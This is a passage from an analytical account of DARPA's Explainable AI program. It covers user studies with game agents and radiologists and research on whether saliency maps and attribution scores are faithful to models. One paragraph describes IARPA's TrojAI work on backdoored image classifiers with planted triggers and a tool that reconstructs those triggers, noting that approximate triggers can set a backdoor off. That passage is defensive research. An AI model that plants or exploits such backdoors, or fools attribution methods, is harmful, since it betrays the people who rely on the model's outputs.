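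Satisfaction scores can rise without any gain in understanding because the scale measures a feeling. Hoffman and colleagues noted that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and that asking them to explain their reasoning can correct this. They also warned that explanations can suppress curiosity and reinforce flawed mental models, such as when they overwhelm people with detail or make it hard to ask questions. In a study outside the program, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), participants preferred and trusted one type of explanation but recognized AI errors better with another.

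How well people perform with a system can also differ from how well they understand it. Hoffman and colleagues cited an older study in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited and sometimes wrong understanding of it. In another study, people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting it. The team therefore recommended testing mental models in more than one way.

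One way to assess users' mental models is to show them new cases and ask what the system will do, how confident they are and why. Another is to compare a user's account with an expert's. The team broke an expert's explanation of cruise control into six propositions, one of which was that a magnet is mounted on the drive shaft. A user whose account contained three of the six would score 50% for completeness. This takes far more work than a questionnaire, which may be why Mueller and colleagues found that few earlier studies had looked at mental models directly.

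Mueller, Veinott and colleagues wrote in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) that an explanation should raise trust only where trust is justified. Suppose a classifier labels 100 clips and gets 80 right. One analyst accepts exactly those 80 labels. Another also accepts 80, but 18 of them are wrong, and she overrides 18 correct ones. Measuring only how often they accept the classifier's labels would rate the two analysts the same, although the first makes no mistakes and the second makes 36.

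### Four experimental conditions

With IHMC's help, the Naval Research Laboratory prepared a template for the teams' first experiments. Gunning and Aha listed four conditions under which users would perform the same task:

- without explanation, using the team's system with its explanations turned off
- with explanation, using the same system with an explanation for every output
- with partial explanation, leaving out some features of the explanations
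- control, using a state-of-the-art system that offers no explanations

Each comparison measures a different effect. Suppose analysts sort 70% of clips correctly with the explanations off, 78% with them on and 75% with the control system. The explanations raise accuracy by 8 percentage points, but replacing the ordinary system with the explainable one raises it by only 3, because the explainable model is worse at the task. If analysts reach 77% with only a saliency map, the rest of the explanation adds just 1 point. A post-hoc method such as LIME leaves the model unchanged, so the control can be the same model with its explanations off.

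The teams ran their first formal evaluations in the fall of 2018 and presented the results at a program meeting that winter. DARPA scheduled two more rounds for the second phase. Each team had its own test problems in the first round, so nobody could rank the methods by comparing results. If one method produced a large gain on an easy game and another produced a small gain on a hard video task, the difference might come more from the tasks than from the explanations.

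### StarCraft players and an agent built to fail

Charles River Analytics tested whether explanations could help people work with an unreliable AI teammate. Druce and colleagues recruited people who had played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours. In the team's custom game, the player defends a base with two groups of five marines against waves of creatures called roaches, and can hand one group to an AI agent. Players earn points for surviving marines and for the health of a supply depot, so they benefit from knowing when the agent will help.

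The team deliberately made the agent perform badly in about a third of the waves. When the agent recognized certain situations, such as an enemy in the bottom left quadrant of the map combined with an odd number of marines, it stopped attacking and walked toward the enemy.

Participants first did the whole task themselves, then played with the agent, and finally played with it again after studying explanations. The explanations accompanied a replay and gave the factors behind each of the agent's actions, using the causal models described in the previous section. An experimenter taught participants to use the interface and had them read explanations aloud and reflect on their meaning.

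Afterward, the participants had better mental models and scored better with the agent. They were better at choosing when to use it and found ways around its faults. For example, the team often saw players who understood the rule about the bottom left quadrant use their own marines to draw the enemies elsewhere. The team found no evidence that mental models or performance improved significantly without explanation.

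This is good evidence for IHMC's model, because understanding and performance improved together. But the paper gives no sample size, and the result reflects the guided tutorial as well as the explanations. The agent's planted failures also followed short rules that stayed the same across waves, whereas the team's earlier Amidar agent had no such rules to discover. The experiment shows that people can use a correct account of an agent's flaws, but finding that account may be harder.

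Even correct explanations did not persuade everyone. Some participants understood them but rejected them because they thought a human would never fail in that way. Others dismissed the agent as "terrible" after a few failures and were reluctant to use it at all. Druce and colleagues partly attributed this to commercial games, whose developers make sure computer-controlled units perform as players expect.

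Many participants also explained the agent as if it were a person, saying it was scared of big enemies or got overwhelmed. Its behavior could be as simple as attacking whatever was nearest, but one player thought it was going for the biggest enemy. These ideas were hard to correct. Showing participants clearly contrasting examples of good and bad play helped, with each example explained consistently in the language of the game.

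The team's first attempt in StarCraft II had been less successful. It used a more complicated scenario that needed a very sophisticated agent. Participants had no background in AI and would spend only about an hour with the explanations, so the team decided that no explanation could cover the agent's many behaviors. Druce and colleagues concluded that a simpler, more consistent agent may make a better teammate than a more capable one.

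### From saliency maps to after-action reviews

Oregon State's team asked when people would want a particular AI to make decisions on their behalf, a question close to the one facing DARPA's test operator. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a series of experiments on this question.

For the first, the team built a strategy game in which an agent controls a tank in the middle of a map and must decide which of four quadrants to attack. The 124 participants had no training in AI. Each of them saw one of four versions:

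- no explanations
- saliency maps, which showed where the agent focused
- reward bars, which showed the kinds of reward the agent expected from each action
- both saliency maps and reward bars

Reward bars split a single prediction into parts. For example, an agent might expect 60 points from attacking the first quadrant and 50 from attacking the second. The bars might show that the 60 points are 90 for destroying enemies minus 30 for damage to friendly units, while the 50 points involve no damage. The user can then see that the agent is accepting damage for a larger gain, which a map of where it focuses would not show.

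Participants worked through 14 of the agent's decisions in a two-hour session. They predicted each decision, then saw the actual decision and any explanation. At the end, they wrote down how they thought the agent worked, and the researchers scored these descriptions with a rubric.

Only the group that saw both types of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the group that saw none. Reward bars helped people predict the agent's next move more than saliency maps did, but every group's success varied widely from one decision to another. No group showed evidence of getting better at predicting over time. This weakens the case that people will build an accurate general picture from many local explanations, at least over 14 decisions.

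Dodge and colleagues suspected that part of the problem lay in the agent, because people might not be able to form a coherent mental model of an agent that had no coherent model of its own. So they built a new agent to play a StarCraft II game. It learned to predict how the game would develop and compared possible moves by searching ahead, which produced a tree of moves and predicted outcomes. The team regarded the full tree as a sound and complete explanation of a decision, but it was too large to show, so users explored a selection of its branches. Learned components supplied the predictions and values in the tree. Users could therefore see that the agent predicted a better outcome for one move than another, but not why the learned components made those predictions.

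In a study with 22 students, half saw explanations from this kind of agent and half saw explanations from one that did not look ahead. The researchers counted comments about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations. Participants who could explore the tree made 48 such comments, and the other group made 20. Ten of the 11 students in the first group made at least one, compared with 5 of the 11 in the second.

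The team called this encouraging, but the count measures engagement more than understanding. The second group's display showed only one level of the tree, so its members had less to comment on. The researchers also put confusion about an explanation in the same category as finding a fault in the agent's reasoning.

The researchers watched people use the system and noticed that participants had to invent a way to study the agent as well as work out how it behaved. To give them a method, the team adapted the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the mid-1970s. In the team's version, a facilitator first explains the game and the agent's objective. For each decision, the participant then goes through what should happen, what did happen, why it happened and what to learn from it. Finally, the participant draws conclusions from all the decisions together.

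The early version of the review process used index cards and drawings of the explanations. Eleven participants answered its questions at every third decision in a game with 22 decisions. The team later built the questions into the software and ran a controlled comparison over Zoom, with participants who knew strategy games but had no background in AI. All of them used the same explanations to look for flaws in the agent's reasoning, but only some followed the review process.

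People who followed the review process filed 13.2 problem reports on average, and the others filed 6.3. More reports would not help if most were mistaken, so the researchers also measured recall, the share of ten known flaws that a participant found, and precision, the share of a participant's reports that described real flaws. A participant who files 12 reports, 6 of which identify different known flaws, has a recall of 6/10, or 60%, and a precision of 6/12, or 50%. Reporting everything that looks odd would tend to raise recall and lower precision, but the review process significantly improved both.

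This is strong evidence that a structured process helps people find flaws, though the paper does not give the sample size for this comparison. The comparison does not show how much the explanations contributed, because both groups had them. Measuring that would require a third group that followed the process without explanations.

Dodge and colleagues concluded that explaining an AI system is a form of education. They saw no reason to expect one type of explanation to be best for every user or situation, just as nobody would expect one diagram to teach every student. The choice of measure also depends on what the user needs to do. If an operator needs to anticipate a drone's next turn, predicting its actions is a good test. If she has to decide which missions to give it, a written account of its strengths and weaknesses may be more informative.

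### Radiologists and example-based explanations

Rutgers tried its Bayesian teaching method on doctors. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used the method to explain a neural network that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Matt Turek, who helped lead the XAI program at DARPA, described the work in his briefing slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, as a collaboration with GE Healthcare and noted that pneumothorax is a common battlefield injury.

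The network estimates the probability of pneumothorax at each pixel. It then labels the X-ray positive if enough pixels have a high probability. The team's version used a smoother decision rule for this final step, with 90% accuracy.

To explain a label, the method chose four X-rays from the training data, one for each possible outcome: a correct positive, a correct negative, a false alarm and a missed case. It sampled 10,000 such sets, fitted a copy of the decision rule to each set alone, and checked how each copy would label the target image. It then picked a set whose copy gave the network's own label with near certainty. The examples were therefore ideal for teaching a copy of the decision rule, and the experiment tested whether they would also teach a radiologist.

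Participants also saw a saliency map of each X-ray. In earlier work with ordinary photographs and non-experts, the same team had found that examples helped people recognize when an AI was right, while saliency maps helped them notice its errors.

Seven radiology residents in New York and London took part, along with one medical student. They first diagnosed an X-ray themselves, then looked at the four examples and the target's saliency map, and then predicted the network's diagnosis. They predicted 6 of 8 diagnoses correctly on average, and each got between 5 and 7 right.

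The researchers had selected the eight X-rays so that the network was wrong on half of them. Someone who guessed at random, or who assumed the network always diagnosed correctly, would be right about 4 times out of 8. Folke and colleagues also found that participants' predictions followed the network's answers even after accounting for the participants' own diagnoses.

That is a real improvement on guessing, but the examples may not have caused it. The saliency map in this study showed the network's probability for each pixel, which the network also used to reach its diagnosis. Participants saw the map for the target X-ray just before making their prediction. A large bright area would have been a strong hint that the answer was positive, whatever they had learned from the examples. The study had no condition without explanations, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the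 examples.

Participants then decided whether to certify the network for images similar to the one shown, after seeing its diagnosis with either a saliency map alone or both examples and maps. They were more likely to certify the network when its diagnosis was right than when it was wrong, which Folke and colleagues took as a sign of appropriate trust. But doctors could do this by reading the X-ray themselves and rejecting any diagnosis they disagreed with. To credit the explanations, the team would have needed to show that doctors did worse without them.

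Turek reported that the radiologists could predict the algorithm's output better than they could predict the condition. Given how the team chose the X-rays and what the maps showed, this does not mean that the radiologists understood the network better than they understood pneumothorax.

### What the program concluded from its user studies

According to Turek, about 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies. About 10,800 went through an experiment unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Researchers supervised the other 1,900 in person or by video call. Turek cited a May 2019 report on the first phase and did not specify whether the total included the later rounds.

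His main conclusions were:

- Users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give decisions.
- Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need the help.
- Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and they are particularly valuable for unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation can make performance worse.
- The measures can change over time.

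The finding about preference is the least useful for DARPA's goal, since people may like explanations that do not help them. The other findings are more qualified than DARPA's 2016 expectation that explanations would greatly help analysts, because they describe explanations working under conditions that a busy analyst may not meet. If she has to review hundreds of flagged clips, reading each explanation could take more effort than it is worth, especially if most of the clips are easy.

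Explanations that help when the AI is wrong will look better in experiments where it is often wrong. The agent in the StarCraft study failed in about a third of waves, and the network in the Rutgers study had misread half the X-rays shown. Suppose explanations raise the share of wrong outputs that a user catches from 40% to 60%, but also raise the share of correct outputs that she rejects from 5% to 8%. If 500 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, she catches 100 more errors and rejects 15 more correct outputs. If only 100 are wrong, she catches 20 more errors but rejects 27 more correct outputs, so she makes more mistakes than she would without explanations. The teams had good reason to include many errors, because they would otherwise have needed far more trials, but the benefits they measured may not carry over to a reliable system.

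Other teams had some positive results. Gunning and Aha reported that SRI's explanations had substantially improved performance in initial studies, though they gave no figures. Berkeley researchers let users give written advice to a self-driving system. Turek reported that this improved safety and raised trust significantly more than explanations alone.

Another Berkeley method, Guided Zoom, used explanations to improve a classifier's accuracy. It compared the parts of an image behind a prediction with the evidence the classifier had relied on in training, and could then correct the prediction. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on images of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The gains were modest, but they show that explanations could improve accuracy, a possibility that DARPA's original chart of the trade-off left out. Because they came from adding a step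 to a deep network, they do not settle whether readable models have to be less accurate.

### Software, papers and evidence of use

The program's software library became the XAI Toolkit, which has a public website, XAITK. The teams also built the games and test environments for their experiments.

IHMC's research continued to appear after the program ended. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, a page on Clancey's website, lists twelve papers, reports and presentations from 2018 to 2023 that he worked on with members of the team or presented himself. They include the literature review, a model of explanation as an exploratory process, and recommendations for testing how well people and AI systems work together. This advice does not depend on a particular type of model, so it can remain useful after the image classifiers and game-playing agents that the program studied are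 no longer used.

Turek's slides show two routes toward practical use: the Rutgers project with GE Healthcare, and a collaboration with TrojAI, a program run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. TrojAI deals with poisoned classifiers, in which an attacker has planted a backdoor that causes wrong answers whenever a trigger, such as a colored patch, appears in the input.

A team at Carnegie Mellon built a tool that generates altered images to show what the trigger for a classifier's backdoor might look like. A person can then test the suspected triggers to confirm whether someone has poisoned the classifier. According to Turek, a person using the tool did better than the automated systems available in September 2020. The team also found that an approximate trigger is enough to set off the backdoor, so someone other than the original attacker could exploit it.

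This work served a very different user from the analyst and operator in DARPA's original case. The tool's user inspects a model for hidden faults before anyone relies on it, which is closer to the developers' work that Gunning had been glad to leave to others.

Both projects were research collaborations. Neither Turek's slides nor the toolkit's account of the program documents a military or commercial system in regular use that relies on the program's explanations. Such a system may exist, since defense users do not always publicize their software, but the public record of the program's results is mainly experiments, papers and code.

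## Whether explanations describe what the model does

DARPA's measures of explanation effectiveness left out faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Faithfulness is different from plausibility, which is how correct the explanation looks to a person.

Suppose the classifier from the loading-dock example computes its "truck" score as 0.1 + 0.8 × dock, where dock is 1 if a loading dock is visible and 0 otherwise. The truck itself has no effect on the score, so an explanation that cites large wheels and a cargo box is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation would cite the dock in the background, but this looks like a mistake, and a user may blame the explanation tool for the classifier's fault.

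If the classifier instead computed 0.1 + 0.8 × truck, the sentence about wheels and a cargo box would be roughly faithful, even with the same sentence and photograph. Judging faithfulness therefore requires an experiment on the model, such as removing the dock and checking the score.

An explanation can match a model's outputs on every test image and still describe the wrong computation. Suppose a classifier detects docks, and in the test set every truck stands at a dock and no other picture has a dock. A rule for detecting trucks would then agree with the classifier 100% of the time, even though the classifier is detecting docks.

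### Saliency maps and random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In their model randomization test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the saliency maps before and after. They randomized the layers one after another, starting nearest the output, until the whole network was random. They also tried randomizing a single layer while leaving the others trained.

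"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes a data randomization test that trains a network on images with shuffled labels until it gets more than 95% of those labels right. The network can only do this by memorizing the labels, so it does no better than chance on new images. If a saliency map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it cannot explain how images relate to their labels.

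The team ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and both tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. When the team randomized the weights, plain gradient maps, which show how fast the class score changes with each pixel, changed substantially, and so did Grad-CAM maps. But the maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, stayed almost the same. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together to get finer detail, failed in the same way.

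Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The method moves in steps from a baseline, usually a black image, to the real image, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies each average by the change in that pixel's value. When the model's weights were randomized, the rank correlation between the new positive and negative scores and the original ones fell to about zero almost immediately. But the outline of the bird in the test photograph was still visible, so an analyst could easily mistake the map for a real explanation.

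This is largely because the method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel has the value 0, so its score is 0 whatever the gradient. The map therefore traces the digit even if the model's weights are meaningless. Adebayo and colleagues got very similar pictures from an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

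The tests can rule a method out, but they cannot show that it is faithful. A method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would pass, because the pattern would change with the weights. The result also depends on the similarity measure. On a measure of structural similarity, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception kept some of the highest scores, along with those of the two methods that failed. The team described its work as a step toward more rigorous evaluation, not a verdict on existing methods.

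*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) re-examined the tests and found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to random weights. It also cautioned that the outcome may depend on how the weights are randomized, and that randomizing them may make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. A map could then change because of the noise, even if it had never tracked what the network learned. Adebayo's team had drawn its random weights from two different distributions and got identical results, which only partly answers these objections.

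Researchers still use both tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied them to networks that locate objects in pictures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to HiT, an image classifier designed so that people can interpret it patch by patch. HiT is a transformer, the type of network that also underlies current language models. Randomizing the weights changed HiT's maps considerably, though less by one measure of correlation than by another. The paper took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model actually uses, but the test cannot establish that.

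### Stories about game-playing agents

People who look at a saliency map usually infer from it why the model behaved as it did. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined such inferences about reinforcement-learning agents. Jensen also worked on Charles River's XAI team. Among 90 papers, the researchers found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behavior, and collected 46 claims from them. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the behavior, but only three came with any further experiment.

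They then tested three such claims. They used versions of two Atari games that let them change the game's state directly, rather than blurring or masking pixels, so every altered picture was one the game could have produced.

In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Agents often clear a narrow tunnel through the wall, and a saliency map may highlight the area around it, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the map should still highlight the tunnel when the whole wall moves sideways. But when researchers moved the bricks, the highlighting weakened on the left and strengthened on the right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together did not reproduce the original pattern either.

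In Amidar, a player traces paths around a board while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, so the agent might have been using the score to track its place in a memorized route. The researchers reset the score at intervals, randomized it, froze it or made it count down. All four changes hurt the agent's play to different degrees, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 across the interventions.

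The last claim was that the agent watches enemies that come close. This looked right to people watching the game, but over 1,000 frames of play there was no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency. Moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect on their saliency.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. Their experiments mostly show that people's interpretations of the maps were wrong, which doesn't always mean that the maps were. If the Breakout agent does treat a tunnel on the left differently from one on the right, then a map that changes when the tunnel moves is faithful, and the mistake was to assume that the agent had learned a general concept of a tunnel.

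Druce and colleagues encountered that assumption with their own Amidar agent, which they had trained with a different algorithm, DQN. They had chosen the game after rating 1980s video games on how strategically interesting they were. The agent usually finished all or most of the first level. It sometimes moved toward an enemy and turned onto a side street at the last moment, which a viewer would naturally describe as dodging.

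In fact, the agent had memorized its moves. Its score collapsed when the team changed the game, even if they only moved the player to another part of the board. The team compared the agent to an actor who can explain why he stormed out of the room only by saying it was in the script, and who has no idea what he would have done in a different scene.

The team called such actions fundamentally unexplainable, which is slightly overstated, because "It learned this move for this situation" is a faithful explanation. But that explanation doesn't help an operator predict what the agent will do in a new situation. The explanation she would want, that the agent turned to avoid the enemy, would have been false, and a method built to generate plausible explanations might well have produced it.

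In follow-up experiments, all the algorithms the team tried did worse in environments that differed even slightly from those used in training, some more than others. After training on 10,000 levels of CoinRun, a game with many generated levels, an algorithm called PPO handled 90% of new levels and another, called DQN, handled 80%. When balancing a pole from unfamiliar starting positions, PPO kept it up for the full 500 steps in 92% of tests and DQN in 82%. So an agent's ability to generalize is worth testing before anyone tries to explain the agent's behavior.

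### Methods that disagree

Different explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled two explanations of a loan denial. In one, bankruptcy counted toward the denial, and in the other it counted against it.

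The data scientists did not expect the raw numbers to match. They cared about which features came out on top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned this into six measures of agreement. Four of them compare the top k features, as in this invented example of a loan decision with k = 4:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt (−) | Debt (−) |
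| 2 | Income (+) | Age (+) |
| 3 | Age (+) | Income (−) |
| 4 | Savings (+) | Job (+) |

Debt, income and age appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 3/4. Only debt has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 1/4. Debt and age each have the same sign in both lists, so sign agreement is 2/4. Only debt matches in both rank and sign, so signed rank agreement is 1/4. The other two measures compare the order of any set of features the user chooses.

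The team applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. The methods were LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods. SHAP gives each feature its average effect on the output over all the orders in which the features could be added. One dataset covered 4,937 defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. For a neural network trained on this data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was similar or smaller for a simpler logistic regression.

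On news articles, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and SHAP scored superpixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things, as LIME and RISE did for the loading dock. But a user who wants to know why the model denied a loan rarely knows which measure fits her question. In 86% of responses to an online study by the same team, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know how to resolve the disagreement.

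*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them more, and letting the developer control how much. This might make a model easier to work with, but it makes agreement weaker evidence that the explanations are correct, because it is harder to rule out that two methods agree and are both wrong. People can also deliberately mislead attribution methods by building a model or altering an input so that the explanation hides what the model relies on.

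### Looking for a cue nobody suspects

People often use explanations to find spurious cues, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. Selvaraju and colleagues found one when Grad-CAM highlighted hairstyles in the images given to their doctor-and-nurse classifier. But people already know the gender stereotype about these jobs, so they have some idea what to look for.

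Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a model relied on the added cue, they inserted it into images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

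They then compared explanations from the two kinds of model. When they knew the cue and tested images that contained it, feature attributions could reveal a visible cue such as the tag but were less effective for the blurred background. When the test images did not contain the cue, none of the methods could conclusively show that a model relied on it.

The explanations in the second result may still have been faithful. A local explanation covers only the image being classified, so if a classifier relies on hospital tags and the doctor inspects only X-rays without tags, even a perfect saliency map will not reveal the problem.

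The team's other finding does count against faithfulness, because attribution methods sometimes highlighted the cue even for normal models, which did not rely on it. A developer who trusted a highlighted tag might therefore spend weeks fixing a fault that the model doesn't have.

In a user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some had been told about possible spurious cues. None of the explanations helped those who had not been told. Among those who had, only one method was effective, and only for visible cues. That method measures how much a model depends on concepts the user chooses.

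*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a way to compare all types of explanation method when the cue is unknown, and argued that some of them may be effective after all. The two positions are compatible if explanations contain traces of an unknown cue that a calculation can detect but a person inspecting a few pictures would miss.

### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

All these results come from particular models and datasets, so they don't show whether a better attribution method would avoid the problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of these problems are unavoidable for any method that shares two properties with SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

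The first property is completeness. The scores Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on must add up to the difference between the model's output for the input x and its average output over a set of baseline inputs X:

Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … = f(x) − E[f(X)]

The second is linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature must get the score it would get from its own function alone.

These sound like reasonable demands, but a simple example shows the problem. Suppose two models give loan applicants an approval score based only on income, in thousands of dollars:

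| Income | 20 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

An applicant earns 50, and the baseline consists of two earlier applicants who earned 20 and 80. Both models output 0.50 for her and average 0.30 over the baseline, so by completeness income gets a score of 0.50 − 0.30 = +0.20 in both. Yet earning 5 more would help her under model A and hurt her under model B. The score compares her with people whose incomes are far from hers, while she is asking about small changes to her own.

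The proof generalizes this. If a model ignores all but one of its many features, linearity and completeness force that feature's score to be f(x) − E[f(X)]. One can then choose any behavior near x and adjust the model's outputs farther away to produce any desired score. So for any two behaviors near x, there are two models that behave in those ways and get the same score.

A person who sees only the score cannot tell the two models apart. If she answers "more income helps" with probability p, she is right about model A with probability p and about model B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, just as they would if she ignored the score and guessed. In the theorem's terms, specificity plus sensitivity cannot exceed 1.

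The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range the question is about. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to include models with the chosen behavior near x and straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are easily rich enough, but linear models are not, and attribution methods generally describe linear models correctly.

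This worst-case result shows that the scores come with no guarantee, but training might rarely produce pairs of models like A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and asked whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They got the true answers by changing each feature slightly and rerunning the network.

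SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because they depend only on the model's behavior near the input x. On images, every method performed about as well as random guessing. But the team treated each pixel as a separate feature, and people seldom care about a small change to one pixel. The image results are therefore weaker evidence about maps that highlight whole regions.

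These errors can affect serious decisions. The team cited a cancer-trial study that took near-zero Shapley values, the type of score SHAP computes, to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion does not follow.

Running the model many times is more reliable. To find out whether an output depends on a feature, one can try random values of that feature and see whether the output moves. The team showed that if the output can change no faster than L per unit of the feature, n tries will detect a change of size ε within a distance δ with a probability of at least

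1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tries are enough for a 92% chance. The number of tries needed rises steeply with the number of features, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features. The team noted that RISE and similar methods, which also query the model repeatedly, often do better than SHAP in practice, but nobody had proved when they are reliable.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. If trucks and docks nearly always appear together, one training run may produce a classifier that relies mostly on trucks, and another may produce an equally accurate one that relies mostly on docks. A faithful ranking has to differ between the two classifiers, so it is not stable. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them, unless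 it leaves the two features unordered, which makes it incomplete.

A computer has checked the core proof in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, so the logic is very likely sound. How much the theorem matters depends on the user. A company that retrains its model every month and gives customers reasons for its decisions may find that those reasons change while the model's accuracy stays the same. An analyst with one fixed model needs a ranking faithful to that model, which the theorem does not rule out. The preprint also works out the effect for boosted trees, random forests and lasso regression, which people mostly use for tabular data rather than language or vision.

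### Rudin's case for readable models

Another response is to stop explaining black boxes and use models that people can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, limited her argument mainly to high-stakes decisions and to finding faults in models. She gave five reasons:

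1. **Accuracy does not have to suffer.** On structured data with meaningful features, simple models often do about as well as complex ones.
2. **Explanations of black boxes are not faithful.** An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be a readable replacement for it, and nobody would need the black box.
3. **They often leave out too much.** A saliency map shows where a network is looking but not what it does with that information. Rudin showed a picture of a husky in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same.
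4. **Black boxes are hard to combine with outside information.** COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot adjust for it.
5. **They invite human error.** COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of assessments will contain at least one mistake.

Her evidence for the first point included a three-rule model, based only on age and past crimes, that predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. In her earlier work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, but being able to interpret the results helped her team find errors in the data and build more accurate models.

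This led her to criticize DARPA's chart of the trade-off. She objected that the chart lacked data and that nobody had said which algorithms or problems it compared. She also asked whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. She worried that belief in the trade-off kept researchers from trying to build readable models.

DARPA had labeled the chart notional, and Gunning and Aha wrote only that there "seems to be" an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability. But DARPA used the chart to help justify the program, so Rudin was right to ask for evidence. The three-rule model is a clear counterexample to the idea that the most accurate model is always the least readable.

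Her second reason needs some qualification. A complete and perfectly faithful explanation would amount to a copy of the model, but an incomplete explanation can still be true. "The score falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when the dock is removed" leaves out almost everything about a network, but anyone can check it. The more serious danger is an explanation that predicts the model's outputs well but gives the wrong reasons.

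Rudin illustrated this with COMPAS. The news organization ProPublica had approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Because race is correlated with both, a model that uses race can approximate one that does not. Rudin argued that ProPublica had therefore not shown what COMPAS computes. She suggested calling such approximations summaries of predictions instead of explanations.

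The strongest objection to Rudin's proposal is that it does not cover the tasks for which people most need deep networks. Nobody has built an inherently interpretable model that matches large networks on general language or vision tasks. Rudin acknowledged that deep learning has major performance gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but she argued that developers can build some interpretability into a network without losing accuracy.

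That can help, but it leaves much of the network unexplained. UCLA's And-Or graphs still relied on a deep network to find a truck's parts. HiT shows which image patches mattered, but not what the network found in them. This is close to Rudin's own criticism of saliency maps.

Readable models can also be harder to use than they look. Krishna and colleagues cited an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at catching the models' mistakes. A company that sells predictions also has little reason to publish three rules that anyone could copy. Rudin considered this a major obstacle that only policy could remove.

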